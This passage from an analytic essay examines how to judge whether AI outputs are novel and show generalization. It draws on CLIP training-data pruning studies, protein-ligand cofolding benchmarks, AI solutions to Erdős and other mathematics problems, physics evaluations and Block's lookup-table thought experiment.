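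The test images in these datasets fall outside the hull even though they come from the same sources as the training images, so falling outside it is not evidence that image models generalize far beyond their data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when the training and test distributions are the same. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) proposes the hull as a test but acknowledges that it becomes useless when there are more dimensions than training items. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images lie only a limited distance outside the hull, so distance from the hull might be more informative than whether an image is inside it.

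The result also depends on how we represent the items. If we plot each pair of five-digit numbers as a point on a plane, the hull of a million random points fills almost the whole square, and only about 4 test pairs in 100,000 fall outside. A neural network would more likely receive each digit as ten numbers, nine of them 0 and one of them 1. An average of 0s and 1s is 0 only if they are all 0, and 1 only if they are all 1. So no pair encoded this way is an average of other pairs, and every unseen pair falls outside the hull.

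| Definition of "outside" | Unseen five-digit pair | Six-digit pair |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible under P | Inside | Outside |
| Absent from the training sample | Outside | Outside |
| Outside the hull, each number as one coordinate | Almost always inside | Outside |
| Outside the hull, each digit as ten 0s and 1s | Outside | Outside |
| In a new domain | Inside | Outside, if length defines the domain |
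| New combination of known parts | Yes, of familiar numbers | Yes, of familiar digits |

Three of these definitions classify both kinds of pair the same way, so they can't capture the difference that matters for judging whether the model can add longer numbers.

### Removing similar images from CLIP's training data

Experiments on CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, separated the effect of missing near-duplicates from the effect of a missing domain. CLIP learns from captioned images and classifies a picture by choosing the description that fits it best. It did unusually well on test sets of sketches, paintings and cartoons. Researchers regarded these sets as out-of-distribution because they had built them for models trained on ImageNet, which is almost all photographs, but CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of web images.

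In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained their own CLIP models on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%.

They then removed the advantage that LAION's similar images might give. For each test picture, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, by cosine similarity of embeddings, and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test picture than that image was. For example, if the best ImageNet match for a sketch of a dog scored 0.6, they deleted every LAION image scoring above 0.6. Afterwards the sketches were as far from the pruned data as from ImageNet. The table shows accuracy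 in percent for models trained from scratch on about 200 million images, including ImageNet.

| Training data | Images removed | Sketches | Sketches, paintings and other renditions | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 68.7 |
| Pruned against the sketches | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 69.4 | 68.3 |
| Pruned against all six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 67.9 | 68.1 |

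Removing the similar images from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by about 5 percentage points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that a model trained on ImageNet alone that matched CLIP's accuracy on photographs would classify only about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP therefore kept most of its lead over such models, and the researchers concluded that similarity between training and test images was not the main reason for it.

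If the test picture was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects. They wrote that removing a whole domain would take a near-perfect classifier, and that it was unclear where a domain such as "sketch" should end. A tattoo might count, for example, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

### Removing sketches and paintings altogether

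A year later, part of the same group built that classifier. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, meaning duplicates of test images, from domain contamination, meaning different images in the same style. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They counted images with fine texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions.

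Running the resulting classifiers on the pruned dataset from 2023 showed that at least 6.4% of it, about 11 million images, consisted of renditions. The earlier experiment had removed the near-duplicates but kept this domain in the dataset.

They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which contained images from the wrong domain.

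| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs didn't close the gap.

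The comparison with random images is imperfect because the natural set also lacks ambiguous images, such as collages, which may help with renditions. The last row answers this objection, since putting renditions back was enough to restore accuracy. The classifier for natural images also had a precision of 98% on validation data, so about a million of the 57 million images may not have been natural. Some of the model's 17.8% accuracy could therefore come from renditions that the classifier missed. That accuracy is still far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP generalizes slightly to the missing domain.

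Removing the similar images lowered accuracy on sketches by about a tenth, while removing the domain lowered accuracy on renditions by 55%. The two experiments used different test sets and amounts of data, but the contrast is large. The pruned data of 2023 had no close match for a test sketch but still contained millions of pictures in that style. Someone who searched it only for close matches might have credited CLIP with understanding a style it had never seen. Shallow generalization on benchmarks is similar in that the gains depend on having trained on the type of problem, but not on having trained on the particular item.

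### New domains and new combinations since 2025

Later work shows that the absence of a domain is also a matter of degree, because related domains can partly make up for it. Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% when the training data was almost all photographs. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles but no sketches raised it to 30.1%, and also including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. Adding styles didn't help with very crude line drawings, which have less in common with the other styles.

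Including sketches of some classes in the training data slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the others, from 30.1% without any sketches to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. In related experiments, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that how well a model handled new combinations depended on how many different combinations it had seen, not simply on the amount of data.

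Familiar parts sometimes fail to combine at all. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) studies models that connect an image model to a language model through a trained adapter. The image model may have learned about zebras from pictures and the language model from text, but if the captioned images used to train the adapter include no zebras, the combined model fails to recognise them. The same happened with every concept held out of the adapter's training data.

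As training data grows, it becomes harder to find a domain that is missing from it. Blurred and noisy photographs were once a standard out-of-distribution test, but web-scale data is full of them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. These are covariate shifts, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not, as with six-digit sums. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers. This is good evidence that the models generalize to new distortions, though the distorted pictures showed ordinary objects from ImageNet.

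Li and colleagues also used difficulty as one sign that their images were further from the training distribution than the old ones. They supported this with a direct comparison of image features, which matters because difficulty alone would make the argument circular. If we call a test out-of-distribution because models do badly on it, no model can do well out-of-distribution.

One way to remove a domain from a language model's training data is to use only text from before the domain existed. *Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931, and reports a test of such models on Python programming. The models had never seen a programming language, but the prompt included some Python functions as examples, and with 100 attempts they solved some of the problems. One solved problem was to reverse a function that shifts each letter forward by five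 places. The model's answer repeats the function's calculation with a minus sign in place of a plus. A search of the training data would find nothing like this answer, but the function to be reversed is a near-duplicate of it and appears in the prompt. Changing the sign still required either some understanding of what the code did or a lucky guess among 100 attempts.

### Plotting accuracy against similarity

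If similarity and domain are both matters of degree, measuring how accuracy changes with distance from the training data is a better test than checking whether a match exists. Structural biology has a well-developed example. Many drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that bind in a pocket of a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together.

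Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four cofolding models on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein-ligand structures released after September 30, 2021, when the models' training data ends. None of the structures can have been in that data, so a check for exact duplicates would find none.

For each structure, the benchmark gives the similarity to the closest training structure as

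similarity = pocket coverage × pose overlap

Pocket coverage is the share of the binding pocket that the two structures have in common. Pose overlap measures how much the ligands occupy the same space with similar chemical features. If a training structure covers 90% of the pocket but its ligand overlaps by only 50%, the similarity is 45 out of 100. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand is within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of its true position and its contacts with the protein also score high enough.

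All four models became more accurate as similarity increased. Three quarters of the ligands had similarity scores above 50, so most of these new structures had a fairly close match in the training data. In PoseBusters, another widely used benchmark, the share was 87%.

One advantage of a curve of this kind over a duplicate check is that it doesn't rest on a single threshold. Škrinjar and colleagues show that a threshold can fail badly. AlphaFold 3's developers had counted a protein as new if its sequence was less than 40% identical to every sequence in the training data, but such a protein can still share a fold, a pocket and a way of binding with one in that data.

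The curve also separates a model's ability from the composition of the test set. Suppose a model gets 80% of familiar structures right and 20% of unfamiliar ones. It scores 65% on a test set in which three quarters of the structures are familiar, and 35% if only a quarter are. Training on newer data has a similar effect. Boltz-2 trained on nearly two more years of structures than its predecessor, Boltz-1. The extra data moved more test cases into the high-similarity range, but Boltz-2 did not do discernibly better at a given level of similarity.

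We can also compare the curve with the results of simple copying. Škrinjar and colleagues took the closest training structure, copied its ligand's position onto the new protein and made small adjustments. When similarity was high, this method came quite close to AlphaFold 3's success rate, at least when only the ligand's position counted. High accuracy in that range is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned how molecules bind.

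Results are least certain for the structures least similar to the training data, because there are few of them. In Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* dataset, a slightly smaller version of the benchmark, 76 structures have a similarity below 20, compared with 477 above 80. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports success rates between 16% and 29% for four models on 90 ligands in the lowest similarity range, with AlphaFold 3 scoring highest. Each rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. Isomorphic Labs' newer design system (2026) more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy in this range, so poor performance on unfamiliar structures is not a fixed limit of the approach.

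### When unfamiliar items are also harder

Higher accuracy on items that resemble the training data doesn't prove that the model relies on similar training items, because unfamiliar items may be harder for other reasons. Rare proteins might have awkward pockets, and sketches that resemble nothing on the web might be poorly drawn. In the 2023 CLIP study, accuracy was 35% for sketches without a similar image in the training data and up to 69% for those with a duplicate. Retraining without the similar images lowered accuracy by only 5 points on average. This drop isn't directly comparable to the gap between the two groups, since most sketches had no duplicate to remove, but part of the gap probably reflects how hard the sketches were.

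One control is to test the same items with a method that doesn't learn from the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues used a conventional docking program, which searches for a good fit using approximate physics. They gave it the protein's correct shape and the pocket's location, and scored it on the best of its 25 poses. It did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar structures don't seem to be inherently harder.

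Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE*, reached a different result with a similar control. They compared 50 proteins from families with only one known structure with 50 from families with many. Smina, a docking program that does not learn from these families, succeeded on 62% of the isolated proteins and 86% of the others. Two neural docking programs given the same information had larger gaps:

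| Program | Isolated proteins | Proteins from large families | Gap beyond smina's |
|---|---|---|---|
| smina | 62% | 86% | – |
| SigmaDock | 52% | 80% | about 5 points |
| DiffDock-L | 18% | 54% | about 13 points |

Most of SigmaDock's 28-point gap also appears in the control, a program that had nothing to memorize. Without that control, the whole gap could have been attributed to memorization. The disagreement with Škrinjar and colleagues may arise because the two studies measure familiarity differently, one by the size of a protein's family and the other by the similarity of its closest relative. Counting the best of 25 poses may also have hidden differences in difficulty.

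Missing information can also produce a gap. When Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues gave Boltz-2 only the sequence of each protein, it succeeded on 2% of the isolated proteins and 66% of the others. Without retraining the model, they then added the sequences of related proteins, which these models normally receive. Success on the isolated proteins rose to 46%, while success on the others stayed at 66%. Most of the original gap therefore did not come from a fixed inability to handle unfamiliar proteins.

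The shape of the curve also depends on which kind of similarity we plot. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested co-folding models on 489 unpublished structures of new ligands, all bound to the same protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, and its accuracy had no meaningful relation to how closely a ligand's chemical structure resembled any in the training data. By that measure the model generalized well, but the protein was familiar. Public databases already held up to 326 of the group's structures of it with other ligands, and many of the new ligands bound to the pocket at the same few points as the old ones. AlphaFold 3 usually missed the changes that ligands caused in the protein's shape. It predicted 4 of the 19 cases in which the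 protein's backbone twisted, and none of the 20 in which a loop swung open.

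## New results in mathematics and research

A solution to a mathematical problem seems to be the clearest case of a novel output if nobody has solved the problem before, because the training data then can't contain the solution. Specialists have often searched the literature for one, and other mathematicians or a computer can check a proposed proof. However, establishing that a problem is unsolved is harder than it sounds.

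### "Open" problems with published solutions

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The mathematician Mark Sellke had earlier described them more carefully as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

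Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems and that Bloom had not known of, so it had in effect run a better reverse search than he had. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him as saying that "open" on his site only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." An "open" problem there is therefore one for which a well-informed person's search found no solution, not necessarily one that specialists had tried and failed to solve.

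The same mistake happened again that Christmas. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used a language model to prove problem 333. Barreto announced it as the first Erdős problem that a model had solved autonomously and no human had solved before. A few hours later another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported using the company's Gemini model to go through 700 problems labelled "open". They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about two thirds of those 13 problems already had an answer in print.

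An "open" label is stronger evidence that a problem is unsolved when the problem is well known. Suppose Bloom would have heard of a published solution to an obscure problem half the time. By the formula for updating on an empty search, the label then doubles the odds that nobody has solved it, raising a probability of 50% to 67%. For a famous problem, with many people working on it, he might hear of a solution 99% of the time. The label then multiplies the odds by 100, raising 50% to 99%. Both rates of hearing about a solution are invented to illustrate a real difference between obscure and famous problems.

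### Results that nobody had published

Since May 2026, AI systems have solved several famous problems. The first was the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among N points on a plane. An article from the Mathematical Association of America gives the example of nine points, which form 8 such pairs in a straight line and 12 in a square grid. Erdős conjectured that for large N no arrangement does much better than a grid, and most mathematicians believed him. An OpenAI model used tools from algebraic number theory to find arrangements that do much better than a grid.

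In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, a map given by polynomials can be undone by polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can "blow up". This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

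None of these results was plausibly copied from a finished answer. So many people work on such problems that someone would almost certainly have noticed a published solution. For the unit distance problem, most experts also believed the opposite of what the model showed.

There is also little doubt that the results are correct. Anyone can check an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with algebra. The proofs for Navier–Stokes and local smoothing also exist in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. But passing that check doesn't show that an argument is new, since a formal version of Erdős's 1977 solution to problem 333 would pass too.

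### Help from people and failed attempts

It remains uncertain how much people helped with such results, how many attempts failed, and how much the models borrowed from earlier work. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that most of the public evidence does not come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the extent of human help.

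Human help varied a lot between the announced results. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and that the model had no special training in mathematics and no system built to search for proofs. On Navier–Stokes, TechSpot reports that groups of agents followed different lines of reasoning and that OpenAI researchers passed useful ideas between groups, which gave the researchers some influence over which ideas spread.

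Ideas can also reach a project through people instead of training data. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on a related problem, alleges that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes proof after learning that the two were using a specific method. OpenAI denies this. A search of the training corpus could not settle the dispute, because OpenAI would have heard about the method by word of mouth.

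Sometimes the human contributes only the way of prompting. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when the prompt said a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. Price then gave each attempted solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until the argument seemed correct. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself, so he is very unlikely to have supplied the key ideas.

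Failed attempts usually go unreported. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model produced the mathematical arguments, while staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had paid to attempt without getting a solution.

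Failed attempts at other problems don't make a proof less new or correct, but they matter when people infer from the proof how capable the system is. A model that solves 2% of the problems it tries will produce about ten solutions if its developer tries 500. Nobody could distinguish it from a model that solved all ten problems it tried by reading an announcement that lists only the solutions.

### A list fixed in advance

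One remedy is to choose the problems first and report every result. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) did this in *FrontierMath Erdős* for the research group Epoch AI. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his site, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access or human guidance, but they could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. An attempt counted only if the model proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). Two earlier OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none.

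A lead of two problems would be weak evidence on its own that Astra is better, since its score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But Adamczewski and Bloom made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra resolved those two conjectures every time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It also resolved three others at least once.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
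|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sets whose subsets all have different sums) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (graphs that are nearly two-colourable) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (primes that divide sums of pairs) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 (trees inside graphs) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (graphs that avoid a given subgraph) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Failed attempts account for most of the cost. The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost $1,586 in total. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together, including 172 failures on 56 other conjectures, cost over $220,000. An announcement that listed only the five solutions and their lowest costs would be accurate but very misleading.

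A success rate also depends on who chose the problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that their proof-searching agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%, compared with Astra's 3%. Their list consisted of statements volunteers had already written in Lean, including parts and variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom find that the nine statements come from seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. For another, the answer depended on which definition of density was intended. The other two remain open because the agent settled only some of the parts or a variant.

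The requirement for a Lean proof probably makes the scores on Bloom's list too low. OpenAI's proof about unit distances is 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relies on. A model might find a correct argument for $100 and then exhaust its budget while formalizing it.

The list also helps put later announcements in context. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI had solved many of these in a single release of over 700 proofs that month. That release alone doesn't show how many hard problems remain unsolved, but the list shows that a quarter of its problems were solved within about two months. This fraction is not a success rate for any one system,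 since it counts solutions by anyone, with any number of attempts.

### How much was already in the literature

Choosing open problems excludes only the most direct kind of contamination. Tao lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the facts that announcements leave out. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the literature contains the solution and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known results and techniques, which can amount to genuine research. They add that a solution can be hard to place on this spectrum, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method.

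The AI-generated solution to Problem 659 stays close to earlier work. Grayzel, who checked and submitted it, first thought that the model had closed a substantial gap, but the new part turned out to be a minor case that others had overlooked. The solution to Problem 1196, which Price found with a chatbot, departs further from earlier work. Physics World reports that mathematicians had spent 60 years on the problem, starting from Erdős's formulation in terms of probability. The model took a different route and produced a correct proof in less than a page.

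The unit distance result is a new application of older ideas. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the argument relies crucially on ideas from three earlier groups of mathematicians, "at least in retrospect". Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote it, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited. Nobody had successfully applied them to this problem before, so a search of the earlier literature would have found many of the proof's ingredients but not the proof itself.

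In an earlier social media post, Tao wrote that the more of the work the AI had done, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. The solutions that models found alone were short and mostly used a standard technique, and people often later found a similar result in the literature. Humans did most of the work on the difficult ones. The solutions to problem 1196 and the unit distance problem came later and do not fit this pattern.

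Astra's proof for problem 548 shows how a new result can come entirely from old tools. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A tree is a connected graph without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n vertices contains every tree on k vertices if it has more than (k − 2)n/2 edges. It is easy to prove this for graphs with twice as many edges, and mathematicians had proved many special cases, but not the whole conjecture. As Adamczewski and Bloom summarise it, the proof counts one quantity in two ways:

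1. Write the vertices in every possible order. For each order, count the vertices that share an edge with the first one. Each vertex comes first in (n − 1)! of the orders, and every edge has two ends, so a graph with m edges gives a total of 2m(n − 1)!.
2. Choose any tree on k vertices. An argument by induction shows that the same total is at most C + (k − 2)n!. Here C counts the cases in which the stretch from the first vertex to its neighbour contains a copy of the tree rooted at the first vertex.
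3. If the graph does not contain the tree, C is 0. Then 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree.

Two separate triangles have 6 vertices and 6 edges in total. For trees on 4 vertices, the total in the first step is 2 × 6 × 120 = 1,440, which equals the limit of 2 × 720 for a graph without the tree. Neither triangle has enough vertices to contain such a tree. A seventh edge joining the triangles raises the total to 1,680, so C must be at least 240, and the graph contains every tree on 4 vertices.

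Induction and counting in two ways are among the first techniques that students of this subject learn, and any mathematical corpus has thousands of examples of both. The choice of what to count and the inequality in the second step are new. Comparing the proof with the literature piece by piece could make it look derivative, even though mathematicians had failed to find it since 1962.

Repeated solutions to the same problem provide another kind of evidence. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's four proofs for problem 126 contained three distinct arguments, as did its six disproofs for problem 74. A model reciting a single hidden source would more likely give the same argument each time. The two disproofs for problem 1 were essentially the same, which could mean that they had a common source or just that one approach works best. Distinct arguments could still rely on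 borrowed techniques. Bloom considers problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and he expects it will take some time to work out how the proof relates to the large existing literature.

As solutions appear, it will no longer be certain even that the training data contains no finished answers. Up to late October 2026, no model that Epoch AI had evaluated had a knowledge cutoff later than June, when all 68 problems were still unsolved. For newer models, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before their cutoff and compare all models on the rest, but the number of remaining problems will keep shrinking.

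### Withholding a known discovery

When a model fails on an open problem, the problem may be too hard for anyone, or impossible to settle. Another kind of test uses a discovery that people have already made but the model has not seen, so the testers know that a solution exists and roughly how hard it was to find.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems from its contributors' own research. The contributors have solved them but never posted the solutions online. For the second batch of ten, the organisers ran four AI systems, and thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, which meant the solution needed minor revisions at most. That total combines four systems, so a single system may have solved fewer. The problems also had short proofs, and at least some were easier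 than Bloom's. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, about the first batch, estimates that a university department with the right specialists could solve many of those problems in a week, although a couple had been open for years.

Keeping solutions offline prevents a model from copying them, but someone else may still have published a similar argument. The referees therefore also assessed how novel the solutions were and whether their citations were accurate. Their judgments are more informative than Lean's pass-or-fail result, but also more subjective, and every new system needs another round of refereeing.

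Epoch AI applied the idea to AI research in October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. A partial score like this is more informative than a failed proof because it shows how far the models got. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are not comparable.

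More ambitiously, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The cutoff would remove the theory and everything later written about it, including textbooks, popular accounts and translations. A search for near-duplicates could not remove all of that. The testers would have to keep out later editions and misdated documents, and avoid giving the theory away in their questions.

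Even a perfect 1911 cutoff would leave some of the physics and mathematics behind general relativity in the training data. By 1907 Einstein had published the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and the geometry he needed dates from the 19th century. If the model succeeded, it could not have copied the theory, but people could still argue about how much it relied on that earlier work. A failure would be harder to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so the model might just be weaker in general.

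## Whether novelty shows capability or understanding

A model that knew only the physics of 1911 and derived general relativity would have produced something new and correct. The sixth premise is that such an output is also a sign of capability or understanding.

Novelty and capability can each occur without the other. Suppose we ask two systems to compute 347 × 286, which is 99,242, and only one of them can multiply any two three-digit numbers.

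| | System that can multiply | System that can't multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer is not in the training data | Works out 99,242 | Guesses 98,112, which is wrong |
| Its answer is in the training data | Recalls 99,242, but could have worked it out | Recalls 99,242, and could not have worked it out |

A perfect reverse search would tell us whether an output has a near-duplicate in the training data, but not whether the model could have worked out the answer without one. When there is no near-duplicate, we can usually find out by checking the answer. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* calls novelty a key indicator of a model's ability to generalize, which is plausible only for outputs that pass such a check. When there is a near-duplicate, checking doesn't help, because a model that can work out the answer and one that only memorized it give the same right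 answer. A match therefore doesn't show that the model "only memorized", since it may also be able to work out the answer, just as most people remember that 12 × 12 is 144 and can also multiply.

Novelty describes a single output relative to a corpus, whereas capability is a success rate over a class of tasks, such as all products of three-digit numbers. To test whether a system can multiply such numbers, we would ask it for more products that its training data lacks. We would also have to specify the class because, as with addition, success on shorter numbers may not extend to longer ones.

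### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured such a success rate. They asked theoretical physicists for problems with unpublished answers that a model could not guess. Contributors often changed some parameters of a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem moves a published calculation about black holes from five spacetime dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

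Nobody had published the answers, so a search for them would have found nothing, whichever model was taking the test. The models' success rates still differed widely:

| Model | Right answers out of 50, with web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

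Each model ran only once, so small differences may be noise. A 95% confidence interval for Astra's score of 49 out of 50 runs from about 89% to almost 100%.

Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that solutions leaked. However, leakage is an unlikely explanation for Astra's score. Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions, and the corrected versions agreed with Astra. If Astra had copied the experts' solutions, it would have copied the mistakes too.

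Most of the models did about as well without web search, although many problems require detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of that literature. So the right answers, though new, probably relied on a lot of memorized physics.

The 98% applies to what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. They did not measure how well models choose problems. In their experience, current agents are bad at switching to an easier, equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. When asked to propose problems, the agents dwell on details that physicists find dull.

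### From a new answer to understanding

Some people go beyond capability and argue that a novel answer shows understanding. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The answer is right and has no close match in the training data.
2. Therefore the system did not copy it.
3. A right answer that is neither a copy nor a lucky guess comes from a general rule.
4. A system that applies a general rule for a subject understands the subject.

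The higher the search's recall, the more strongly the lack of a match supports the claim that the system did not copy. Claims about rules and understanding are about what happens inside the system, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether observing behaviour is enough to settle them.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that only looks up its replies. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the questioner answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

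The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence. If that is right, enough behavioural testing could expose such a machine.

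A search of the list in Block's machine would find every reply, so the machine doesn't directly refute the argument from novelty. In another of his examples, which comes closer, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. The game may match no game on record, and Jones's moves will be excellent, but Jones contributes nothing to them. A search of past games can't detect the copying because the moves come from the grandmasters, not from the archive.

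### What finite storage implies

Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. In practice nobody could build it. Suppose the questioner speaks 50 times and chooses from 1,000 remarks each time. The machine would need replies for 1,000⁵⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The same reasoning applies to smaller tasks. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and a list of their sums, at about 17.5 bits each, takes up about 18 gigabytes. A one-megabyte neural network that gets nearly all of the sums right can't be storing the list, which is 18,000 times its size, so it must be using some regularity in the sums.

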